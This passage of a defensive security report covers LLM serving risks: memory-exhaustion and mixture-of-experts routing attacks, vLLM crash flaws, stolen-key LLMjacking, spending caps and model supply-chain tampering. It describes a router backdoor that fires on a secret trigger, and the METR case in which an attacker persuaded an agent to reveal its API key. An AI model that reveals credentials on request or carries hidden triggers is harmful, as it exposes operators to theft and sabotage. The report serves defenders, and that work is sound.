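The table shows other users' average time to first token on vLLM, in seconds. The long answers in the last two columns come from different prompts. ExtendAttack, an earlier attack that lengthens a model's reasoning, also works on its own.

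| Model | No attack | Most effective earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain text | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 (LoopLLM) | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 10.55 (ExtendAttack) | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 (ExtendAttack) | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper's headline range of 75–742 times is for the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze compared with no attack, on Qwen and Gemma. The figure for DeepSeek is 68 times. The paper also gives a range of 20–280 times for Fill and Squeeze compared with earlier attacks. The upper end must refer to a weak attack such as Engorgio, which did not delay Qwen's users at all. The stronger version of Fill and Squeeze caused delays about 20 times as long as the most effective earlier attack on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek. A third range,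 1.5–4 times, is for the time per output token, also compared with earlier attacks.

The table also weakens the paper's claim that ordinary long-output attacks are largely ineffective. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone raised the average wait from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, although it ignores the state of the scheduler. It must have filled the memory, because it caused 773 preemptions. The 3–5.7% figure therefore applies only while memory is free. An operator who has tested a few long requests on a quiet server cannot assume that users will be as well isolated under heavier use.

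The average wait also doesn't show how much longer some users wait than others. In the plain-text attack on Qwen, the average was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds (the 99th percentile). Those requests made up more than a third of the total waiting time.

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time to check which mattered. The full attack produced an average wait of 12.1 seconds in these runs, compared with 3.6 seconds for filling alone. Small requests alone had no effect because they never saturated the memory. Filling alone caused more preemptions than the full attack (854 versus 268) despite the shorter wait, so the preemption count that vLLM reports to monitoring systems is a poor measure of harm by itself. An operator should also watch the waiting queue and the slowest times to first token.

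In a simulation of realistic daily traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because ordinary requests had already used much of the memory. Measuring spare capacity only at quiet times therefore underestimates the risk.

The researchers ran all their attack experiments on their own server. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from the pace at which tokens arrive, and the researchers also tested this method on a real service. In a commercial deployment with two copies of a much larger model, their estimates were right 68% of the time, compared with 87% in the laboratory. They did not attack that service, so it remains unknown how much delay the attack would cause in a large commercial system.

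### Uneven work in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs. If the router sends most tokens to experts on the same GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it to finish before the next layer can start, as *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) explains.

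Developers train routers to spread ordinary text fairly evenly across experts, but usually nothing enforces this balance when the model is in use. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that an attacker with no knowledge of the model can use highly repetitive input to send nearly all tokens to the same few experts. On systems with eight GPUs, time to first token rose by 20% to 148%. A service that normally misses its target for 1% of requests would miss it for 1.4% to 13.6% under attack. Capping output does not help, because the attack slows input processing.

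In theory the imbalance could be much worse. If the router picks k experts per token, the busiest GPU can receive up to

min(k, experts per GPU) ÷ (k ÷ number of GPUs)

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, the limit is 1 ÷ (2 ÷ 8) = 4 times. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts and uses eight, it is 8 times. The measured delays were smaller partly because the attacker cannot choose which experts the repetitive text will overload. When two overloaded experts sit on different GPUs, the work may remain balanced. The GPUs also do other work that does not depend on the experts.

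Spreading a model over more GPUs makes it more vulnerable, because each GPU holds fewer experts and more GPUs have to wait for the busiest one under an ordinary load. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting this spread until better balancing is available, although operators use it for efficiency. Some systems even out the load by moving experts between GPUs, but this takes time and typically happens only about every ten minutes. *Capacity-Aware Inference* explores letting overloaded experts skip some tokens, which would limit the wait but could change the answers. A simple check for extremely repetitive input should catch the published attack, but it may also reject legitimate logs or tables.

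The model file can also contain this kind of attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, altered only the router's weights in three open models. When a secret trigger came before the user's text, the router sent 92–96% of its assignments to chosen experts on one GPU. On ordinary text, it behaved much like the original. In a live test, the slowest times to first token were 43% longer with triggered traffic than with ordinary traffic, and throughput was 14% lower.

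This effect is smaller than the worst results from repetitive text, although the experiments used different models and are not directly comparable. However, the rest of the prompt can be normal, so a check for repetition might not detect the attack. The attacker must know where the operator will place the experts, which is a substantial assumption. But common serving engines place them in numerical order by default, and an attacker could choose neighbouring experts that stay together whether the operator uses two, four or eight GPUs. Moving experts during operation would break the assumption.

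### Requests that crash the engine

Slowing a service by filling its memory takes sustained load, but a software flaw may let a single request stop it completely. A serving engine handles many users in the same process, so if it fails to contain an error, all of them lose their answers and the engine has to restart and reload the model.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists dozens of vLLM flaws from 2025 and 2026, many of which allow denial of service. The list is useful for seeing how such crashes happen. It does not show that vLLM is less safe than a closed engine, because the number of flaws partly reflects how closely people examine popular open-source software.

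vLLM had no upper limit on how many alternative answers a user could request. According to *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an April 2026 entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, a huge value made the server copy the request millions of times until its main memory ran out. This happened before the request reached the scheduler, so a fair queue or a limit on GPU memory would not have helped. The flaw affected every version from 0.1.0 until the developers fixed it in 0.19.0.

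Several flaws concern speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a flaw that let a particular combination of requests produce an invalid token and crash the engine for all clients. Red Hat rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10, and Red Hat's *Bug 2497515 (CVE-2026-54234)* (2026) says it affected versions before 0.24.0. Users could trigger another flaw in GitLab's list without malicious intent. When one form of speculative decoding was switched on, any request that used a common setting to discourage repetition crashed the server.

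Images, audio and video cause similar problems because a small file can expand to use far more memory. In one test, adding 74 bytes to a request raised the server's memory use from about 2.3 to 13.6 GB. The request required no password and only asked the server to count tokens, so a limit on generated tokens would not have helped.

Fixes for such flaws can be incomplete. In one case, the developers limited how long two components could spend processing complex text patterns but missed a third. In another, a limit on the length of decoded audio covered the transcription service but not the chat service. After upgrading, an operator should therefore test every feature that accepts the same kind of input.

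Keeping outside users away from the engine's own interface also helps. The application can build each request itself, pass on only the settings it needs, and reject large values and unknown fields. If customers never use video or structured output, the operator can switch these features off. Some risk remains, because at least one flaw let users crash an image-capable model with text alone.

Running several copies of the engine can keep a service available after one copy crashes, but automatic retries may undo this protection. If a request crashes one copy and the gateway resends it to the others, that single request can crash them all. The gateway should stop retrying a request that has coincided with one or two crashes.

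### Choosing protections

Length limits, quotas and scheduler changes address the memory problem, and patches address crashes. Wang and colleagues discuss most of the memory options but don't report how much each reduces throughput. The drawbacks below are mostly inferred from how each option works.

| Protection | Cost in throughput | Test against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Memory quota for each customer | Memory stays idle if others cannot borrow unused shares | Wang and colleagues argue for it but did not test it |
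| Fair scheduling between customers | Some management overhead; long requests may wait longer | Wang and colleagues argue for it but did not test it |
| Skipping a waiting request that does not fit | Little, and it may use memory better; large requests may wait indefinitely | Wang and colleagues did not test it |
| Reserving memory for the expected answer | Fewer requests run at once | In tests of SGLang, which does this, long delays still occurred |
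| More GPUs sharing one model | Extra hardware and communication between GPUs | Stopped an attack of fixed strength on eight GPUs |
| Separate pools of GPUs | Each pool needs its own copy of the weights and some spare capacity | No attack test in these studies |
| Shorter maximum length | Little, but the service cannot handle long documents | Llama 3.1 with an 8,192-token limit resisted the attack |
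| Patching the serving engine | A restart, and any slowdown in the new version | Depends on the flaw; some fixes missed related ones |

A memory quota is the most direct way to stop one customer from filling the cache, but its size is hard to choose. In the Qwen3-8B example, a 10% quota would give each customer 18,000 tokens, too few for a legitimate 32,000-token request. A 20% quota would allow that request, but five customers could then fill the memory. The quota also has to apply to a person or company rather than an account, because an attacker can open several accounts. Per-account limits on the number of requests have the same weakness.

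A fair scheduler accounts for how much service each customer has already received, so someone with a hundred waiting requests does not necessarily go before someone with one. This would remove most of the head-of-line blocking, but a new request must still wait until there is memory for it. Long answers already running keep their caches and slow each decoding step. The scheduler could also evict the request with the largest cache instead of the newest request. This would put more of the burden on the attacker, but honest users with long documents would lose the most work.

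Admitting requests by expected size is difficult because the server does not know how long an answer will be. Wang and colleagues report that the serving engine SGLang cautiously counts the input and up to 4,096 future output tokens when it decides whether another request fits. With 1,000 input tokens per request and the full reserve, the memory in the earlier example has room for about 35 requests. If the answers turn out to be only 200 tokens long, about 150 would have fitted.

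Reserving memory this cautiously may even make attacks easier. On SGLang, three ordinary long-output attacks made Gemma's users wait an average of 175 to 267 seconds, while the same attacks on vLLM caused waits of 0.13 to 10.55 seconds. One of them, LoopLLM, caused a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze did. Wang and colleagues attribute these delays to the reserved memory, which fills the available budget before the actual memory is full. They compared two complete engines, so other differences may also have contributed. Predicting each answer's length more accurately would waste less memory on ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose requests for which the prediction is wrong.

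When GPUs share one copy of the model, token capacity grows faster than the number of GPUs because the weights take up space only once. With Qwen3-8B, one GPU has room for about 180,000 tokens and eight have room for about 2.2 million, roughly 12 times as many. In the experiments, moving from two GPUs to four greatly reduced the delay, and using eight stopped the attack. But the researchers kept the attack at the same strength, and an attacker with a larger budget could send more.

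The opposite approach is to split the GPUs into separate pools. Two GPUs that each hold a copy of the model have room for about 360,000 tokens together, compared with 475,000 if they share one copy. The operator loses almost a quarter of the token capacity, but an attack on one pool leaves the other free. vLLM recommends separate copies where isolation between users is useful. Each pool must then serve a different group of users, such as anonymous visitors or paying customers, because an attacker can fill both pools if the load balancer sends everyone's requests to both.

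Some of the best evidence supports shorter context limits, although it comes from a side experiment. Fill and Squeeze had no harmful effect on the time to first token with Llama 3.1, and the attacker spent $3.73 per run, compared with $0.75 on Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the 8,192-token limit and the model's tendency to end its answers early. The model can handle much longer texts, so the limit probably came from the test configuration. They consider such limits unsustainable because customers increasingly want long contexts, but an operator can set different limits for different users, and few visitors to a shop's chatbot need a long context.

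Other defences try to recognise hostile requests. Filters that look for strange text can catch many automatically generated prompts, but not the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze. Monitoring customers whose answers repeatedly reach the maximum length is more promising, although some of them will have good reasons for needing long answers. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes PD3F, which combines request scheduling with a method that makes the model more likely to end its answer. PD3F is one of the few designs in the survey aimed at attackers, as most of the others only try to make normal use more efficient.

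A public service on its own GPUs can sensibly start by patching the engine, restricting which settings users can send, and giving anonymous users a short limit and a separate pool. These measures need no new scheduler. If customers share a pool, the service also needs memory quotas or fair scheduling. The operator can test the result on an isolated copy of the service under a normal daytime load, using one test account to fill the memory with long but legitimate requests while a second account sends short questions. The second account's slowest times to first token show how much one customer can delay another.

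## Limiting spending and protecting the keys that pay for it

An outsider can spend a company's money by sending expensive requests to its application, or by stealing the key the application uses to call a model provider. Limits inside the application restrain expensive requests, but someone with a stolen key can bypass them by calling the provider directly. To protect against theft, the company needs spending limits at the provider and good protection for the key.

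### Limits from one request to the whole account

The table runs from limits on a single request to limits on everything a company spends.

| Limit | Attack it restrains | Legitimate use it can harm | Sign of a bad setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | Very long inputs | Questions about long documents | Known customers get rejections |
| Output cap | Answers that do not stop | Long reports and programs | Answers end in mid-sentence |
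| Reasoning budget | Unanswerable questions and planted puzzles | Hard problems | Accuracy falls on hard questions |
| Token-based rate limit | Many expensive requests in a short time | Bursts of work, such as a month's invoices at once | Regular customers get errors at busy times |
| Concurrent requests | One account taking every place on a server | Batch jobs, and offices that share an account | A customer waits while GPUs are idle |
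| Budget per task or agent session | Agent loops, and tools that demand endless steps | Long research or coding tasks | Agents stop just before finishing, and users start again |
| Daily spending cap | Stolen keys, and attacks spread over many accounts | Everyone's, on an unusually busy day | The service stops because of ordinary growth |
| Alarm | None, until someone acts on it | None directly | Staff ignore it, or first hear of a problem from the invoice |

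These signs mostly reveal limits that are too low. A limit that is too high causes no complaints before an attack, so the operator has to find it by comparing each limit with the largest legitimate use in recent records.

With many reasoning models, one output cap covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and the model uses all of them on reasoning, the operator pays for 8,000 tokens and the user gets no answer. A separate reasoning budget of 6,000 would leave 2,000 for the answer. Some services offer only a choice of low, medium or high effort, which influences the length of the reasoning but doesn't limit it, so the output cap still determines the most tokens a response can use.

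A task budget works only if the software checks it before each call. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose calls can cost up to $0.072 each, has $0.10 left and starts 50 calls at once. If the software checks only that some money remains, all 50 go ahead and can cost up to $3.60 in total. To prevent this, a gateway can reserve the maximum cost of each call in advance and return the unused part afterwards, though it will then refuse some calls that would have turned out cheap. Retries and any agents the first one starts have to draw on the same budget. Otherwise, an attacker can get around the limit by making a step fail and triggering retries.

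### Why counting requests fails

Many services limit how many requests an account can send per minute. This works when requests cost about the same. At the illustrative prices used earlier, an ordinary question costs $0.0005 and one with a 32,000-token answer costs about $0.048. A limit of ten requests a minute therefore lets one account spend about $7 a day on ordinary questions or $690 a day on very long answers. Keeping the long answers to $7 a day would require a limit of one request every ten minutes, which would make the chatbot unusable.

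The same problem affects capacity. Li and colleagues ran a model on their own server with 16 AI chips and sent it prompts that cause very long answers. Five such requests a minute increased response times by up to 100 times and, in the worst cases, cut throughput to 1% of normal. A limit of ten requests a minute, which they describe as typical of commercial services, would not have stopped this.

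Counting tokens is much better, but input, cached input and output tokens have different prices. An operator who wants to control the bill can calculate the price of each request and limit that.

A per-minute limit needs to be paired with a limit on total usage, because an account allowed 100,000 tokens a minute can use 144 million in a day, which costs $216 at the illustrative output price. Providers often combine several measures. Google's dashboard for its Gemini models, for instance, shows requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

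### How LLMjacking works

The cloud security company Sysdig dates the first published cases of LLMjacking, the use of stolen access to run models, to mid-2024. The fullest account since then is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had responded to several such break-ins that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

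The thieves usually began with a cloud credential rather than a key for a model. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, lists service account keys (which let programs log in to a cloud account), access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub, and session tokens (which a browser holds after a user logs in). A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake portal that asked visitors to log in to a real LLM service and paste data from it into the portal. The data contained a session token, so the group needed neither the password nor the second login step.

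Other thieves collected model keys that developers had accidentally published on GitHub. They tested the keys with requests for a single token of output, too little to set off an alert.

A cloud credential can be worth more to a thief than a model key because it may let the thief create new keys and switch on new services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents, the victim had never used the LLM services that appeared on its bill. A company has little reason to set a spending limit on services it doesn't use. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, while tracking the spending on the victim's billing page. A cap on the whole bill still works against this method, although a limit on each account does little.

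Some groups specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. Google calls the sellers "LLM Mixers". They run gateways that pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's use and pass requests on to the victims' accounts. One of them, Jet Night, advertised unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it can profit at this price only with stolen keys. Jet Night has also told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the thefts and revoked their keys.

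A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 per call. The same number of ordinary questions, at $0.0005 each, would have cost $250, so the thieves probably used expensive models for long tasks. It would take more than 16,000 subscribers paying $60 each to cover such a bill.

Across the incidents, Google saw charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These figures do not show what a typical theft costs. Google chose which cases to describe and did not report the number of victims or the total loss, as Duggan points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026).

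A stolen key can also leave a small organisation with a large bill. In February 2026, someone used one to run up $82,314 in Gemini charges in about two days at a small software company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

Organisations that run their own models may lose computing time even if no key is stolen, because attackers can use a server left open to the internet. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers from December 2025 to January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. This figure doesn't measure how many real servers attackers get into, but it suggests that they will soon find an open one.

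### What a late alarm costs

A loss of $100,000 a day is about $69 a minute. If an alarm goes off at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., the thief will have spent another $33,000. A hard cap of $2,000 would have stopped the loss after about 29 minutes, without anyone having to respond.

The table repeats this calculation for other cases, using each case's average rate of loss. The last column shows how much a thief could spend if the provider took ten minutes to enforce a cap.

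| Case | Loss per minute | Time to reach $2,000 | Loss in eight hours | Loss in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in one day | $69 | 29 minutes | $33,000 | $690 |
| Victim of Jet Night's supplier | About $2,000 | 1 minute | Nearly $1 million | About $20,000 |
| Software company in Mexico | $29 | 70 minutes | $14,000 | $290 |
| METR | $20 | 101 minutes | $9,500 | $200 |

In the fastest case, charges during the delay in enforcing the cap would have been ten times the cap. Even so, the victim would have lost about $22,000 instead of nearly $1 million.

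A stolen key can be used for weeks without anyone noticing. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. One of its researchers ran agents from a web application on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the application silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal the key it used, and spent about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

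METR's staff were used to huge volumes of requests and to strange error messages, most of them harmless. Not every user of their dashboard could see the requests that had hit a rate limit. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no growing bill to attract attention. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on such a key.

An alarm fails if the billing data arrives late, if the threshold is wrong, or if the recipient mistakes the spending for normal use or lacks the authority to stop the service. A hard cap depends only on the billing data, but alarms are still useful below it. An alert at half the daily amount gives staff time to find out whether the service is under attack or just popular, and to raise the cap if it is popular.

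### What providers enforce

Some providers' "budget" settings have only sent messages. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's earlier description of a monthly project budget, under which requests would "continue to be processed without interruption". According to Torii, which sells subscription management software, OpenAI once had hard caps, removed them earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22.

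OpenAI now offers hard spending limits and alerts. When a project reaches its hard limit, further requests get an error until someone raises the limit or a new month begins. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can go slightly over the limit because enforcement is not instantaneous. The error codes in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* show separate limits for an organisation, a project and a single key. For ChatGPT workspaces, the company states that usage alerts ["do not stop usage"].

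OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that an administrator's key can delete the organisation's hard spending limit, so that key should never be stored on the same server as the keys used to run models.

According to Google's *Billing*, each billing account has a monthly Gemini API spending cap of $250 in the first paid tier, $2,000 in the second and $20,000 or more in the third. Customers move to a higher tier, with its higher cap, automatically as they spend more and their accounts get older. Since March 2026, about a month after the theft in Mexico, customers have also been able to set a lower cap for each project.

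Spending can exceed these caps because Google's billing data can be about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. Batch jobs and agent sessions that are already running may also go over a project's cap. Customers who pay by invoice, often large companies, cannot use the caps. A prepaid balance limits spending, but automatic top-ups remove that limit unless the customer also sets a monthly maximum for them. The cost graphs can take a day to update, so they are of little use for noticing a theft.

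Both companies' caps are monthly, so a thief can spend a lot before reaching one. A service that normally spends $1,000 a day needs a monthly cap of at least $30,000. On the first day of the month, a thief who spends $69 a minute would take more than seven hours to reach it. An operator can enforce a daily cap in a gateway, but requests that a thief sends directly to the provider bypass it. To limit those, the operator needs a program that checks the provider's usage records every few minutes and disables the key when spending is too high.

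The simplest way to find out what a setting does is to give a test project a cap of a few dollars, send requests until they fail, and compare the final bill with the cap.

### When a cap causes the outage

A hard spending cap also lets an attacker stop a service by using up its budget. Other applications on the same billing account can stop too. When a Gemini billing account reaches its monthly cap, Google pauses every project on the account until the first of the next month. If a prepaid balance reaches zero, all the account's keys stop working at the same time.

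Separate spending caps for each user largely prevent one attacker from using up a service's budget. If the daily budget is $2,000 and each user can spend $2, an attacker would need a thousand accounts to exhaust it, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to open. Anonymous visitors can share a separate small budget, perhaps $200, so that a flood of new accounts doesn't affect paying customers. When a budget runs low, the application can also switch to a cheaper model or shorter answers before it refuses requests.

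Per-user spending caps do not protect against a stolen provider key, because the thief's requests bypass the application. The operator therefore needs a separate cap for each application, so that a key stolen from an experimental tool cannot use up the customer chatbot's budget.

A spending cap may also stop a service by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user on Google's developer forum reported about 15 hours of errors after spending only ¥9,089. This is one person's account, and the cause is unclear. But a service that people depend on should have an employee who can raise the cap at any hour, and perhaps a second provider.

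For some services, an outage is worse than a large bill. A hospital might reasonably set its spending cap at several times what it spends on its busiest day and pay staff to respond to alarms at night, while a shop's free chatbot can stop until morning if it reaches its cap.

### Protecting the keys

The most useful restriction on a key is to limit it to the permissions its application needs. A key that works with one inexpensive model is worth much less to a reseller than one that works with every model. Sugue and Duggan report that Google's recommendations include restricting keys by model and usage and denying access to LLM services by default. Permission to create other credentials needs particular care because a thief who has it can replace any key the victim revokes.

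Each application should have its own key, so that the operator can see where unusual spending comes from and revoke one key without stopping the other applications. With the Gemini API, each application also needs its own project to have a separate budget, because keys have no spending limits of their own and all the keys in a project count towards the same cap.

Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If a stolen credential expires after an hour, a thief who spends $69 a minute can run up about $4,200 in charges. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, an hour would still cost about $125,000, so short-lived credentials do not replace a spending cap.

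Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, is a weaker protection than its popularity suggests. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment has an average of 45 days left, and every theft in the table above was over within about three weeks. Rotation does disable old copies that people have forgotten, and it gives staff practice at replacing a key quickly. After a suspected leak, staff should replace the key immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled date.

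Unused keys are an avoidable risk. In October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter internal workspaces at Comet, a company whose Opik platform tests AI applications. According to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026), a flaw in Opik then exposed 29 keys for model providers. One provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet.

Secret scanning searches code for text that looks like a key. It works best before the code leaves a developer's computer, since deleting a key from a public page does not remove it from the project's history or from copies others made. Once a key has been public, the owner should revoke it. Scanning would not have helped METR, whose key was on a running server, and it does not find session tokens that users paste into a fake website. Login methods that resist phishing make passwords harder to steal, but a thief with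 a valid session token may not need to log in.

If an agent can read its own key, someone may persuade it to reveal the key, as happened at METR. The agent can instead send its requests to a separate program that adds the key and enforces the budget. An attacker who takes over the agent can still spend money through that program, but only up to the budget and only while the agent is running.

Charges can keep rising after the owner revokes a key. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted every key. Late billing data could explain this, but so could another credential the developer did not know about. The owner should also look for new keys, service accounts and recently activated services.

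### Recognising unusual use

The evidence on detecting stolen keys is poor. METR now monitors for unusual key usage, and Google recommends watching for several warning signs, but neither METR's account nor the published summaries of Google's advice give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Without these figures, an operator cannot know how many thefts a detector would miss or how much work its false alarms would create.

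Even a small false-alarm rate can make a detector useless. If a company checks 1,000 keys every hour and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the checks, it will raise 24 false alarms a day, or 8,760 a year. If thieves steal one key a year, staff will almost certainly have stopped paying attention to the alerts by the time a theft happens. After its incident, METR worked on removing alerts that were only noise.

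Some events are suspicious enough to justify an immediate response without a statistical model. Google advises treating the unauthorised activation of an LLM service as a critical incident. Other strong warning signs are a request for a model that the application never uses and a new service account that nobody in the company claims to have created. Single-token test requests are weaker evidence, because ordinary monitoring software may send them to check that a service is working.

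An operator can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on a month of past usage records. To check whether the detector would notice a stolen key, a colleague can use a test key from an unfamiliar machine, making a few tiny requests and then rapidly increasing spending up to a low cap. Multiplying the time until somebody revokes the key by the account's maximum spending rate gives a realistic estimate of what a theft would cost.

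## Choosing a model and verifying where it came from

Spending limits and well-protected keys do not protect an operator who installs a harmful model. A team that downloads a model from a hub usually refers to it by an account name and a model name, such as Qwen/Qwen3-8B. A program uses these names to find the files, but the files can change, and so can the person who controls the name. The table lists five steps that give better evidence of where a model came from.

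| Step | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Find the account through the developer's own website | The developer named this account as its own | That the developer still controls it |
| Record a hash of every file | The files are the same as when the team recorded the hashes | Who made them, or whether they were harmless to begin with |
| Keep an internal copy | The service keeps using the files the team checked, if the internal store is secure | That the checks found every problem |
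| Verify a signature | Someone with a particular identity signed exactly these files | That the signer is trustworthy or the model safe |
| Record the ancestry | What the uploader claims to have started from | That the claim is true, or that the new model behaves like the old one |

### Finding the real publisher

Searching a hub for a familiar name is risky because anyone can open an account and upload files under a similar name. In autumn 2026, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, uploaded from seven accounts and disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. These details come from a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

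The attacker targeted people with GPU servers. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The script ran only if the user had allowed code from the repository to run, in which case it started before any model loaded.

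That repository had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not the same as infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or less than 20 cents per download, which supports the warning.

Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. One copy of the main fake was still available when Antipov's report came out. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged the malicious script.

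Popularity doesn't prove that a model is genuine either. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that copied the original's description almost word for word and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, quoted on longform.social, believes someone "almost certainly" inflated both numbers to make the repository look legitimate.

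It is safer to start at the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub. The team can then copy the exact account name into its records, since a fake name may differ from the real one by a single character. This works well for a large company with a well-known website, but it proves much less for an unknown developer, because an attacker could have built the website.

### Names that change hands

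Even a model's correct name may later lead to someone else's files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this happens. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model as lab-a/helper, and other people's programs download it by that name. If the laboratory deletes its account, the downloads fail. An attacker can then register lab-a, upload a different model called "helper", and wait for the programs to download it.

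When a laboratory moves its model to a new account, the hub redirects requests from the old name, so nobody has to change their programs. SC Media explains that the redirect stops working if the old account is deleted and a new owner uploads a model under the same name. If the new owner is an attacker, programs that still use the old name download the attacker's files, with no failed download to warn anyone.

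Unit 42 registered some abandoned names to demonstrate the attack. It also found models with abandoned names in the catalogues that Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the researchers gained access to the cloud infrastructure, and thousands of open-source projects referred to models in a way that left them vulnerable. Customers choosing a model from a large provider's catalogue should therefore ask whether the provider keeps its own checked copy or fetches the files from a hub.

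Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but warned that it still threatened any organisation that "pulls models by name alone". In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype called the attack "essentially repo-jacking by another name", referring to a known attack on abandoned names in software registries. Some registries prevent it by putting a harmless placeholder under the old name. A hub could do the same, but its users cannot do it themselves.

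### Fixing the exact version

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If the file changes at all, the hash changes too, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository that records every change as a "commit" with its own hash. A program that loads a model by name gets the latest version unless it also specifies a commit hash. Specifying the hash, which engineers call pinning, ensures that the program gets the same version every time. Version labels such as "main" or "v1.0" do not guarantee this, because the owner can move them to different files.

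Pinning stops harmful updates from arriving unnoticed. Düzgün (2026) found in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that some attackers plant a model first and activate the attack in a later update. Pinning also helps against name reuse, because the attacker's repository would not contain the pinned commit and the download would fail.

Pinning also stops useful fixes from arriving automatically, so somebody has to review new versions and decide whether to adopt them. If the first version was already malicious, pinning keeps it in use.

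The record should include the tokenizer, the chat template and the configuration as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged but alters the accompanying files and uploads the bundle again. A team that compared only the weights with the original would find a perfect match. Some models also fetch code from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

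Requesting a particular commit hash also doesn't guarantee that the team gets the right files, because the download program may not check what the hub sends. To check the files, the team has to compute the SHA-256 hash of each one and compare it with a value from another source, such as the developer's website, another hub or a colleague's earlier download. A value from the same hub page is weaker evidence, since someone who can replace the file there may be able to replace the hash too.

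### Keeping an internal copy

OODA Loop and Hackread relay advice to store checked models in a trusted internal location. Production servers should load models only from there and ideally have no connection to the hub. If they can reach the hub, one forgotten line of code can still fetch a model's latest version by name.

An internal copy also protects against deletion by the publisher or the hub. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 in early October 2026 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Few businesses will have depended on that version, but the same can happen to a model they do depend on.

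Small models are cheap to store. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing Qwen3-8B (16.4 GB) costs about 33 cents a month. Keeping the copy up to date takes more effort. The internal copy will keep working even if a scanner later flags the original or the publisher withdraws it, so somebody has to watch for such news. The team should also store the hashes separately from the files, because an intruder who can change both could make an altered model pass the check.

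### The intrusion into Hugging Face

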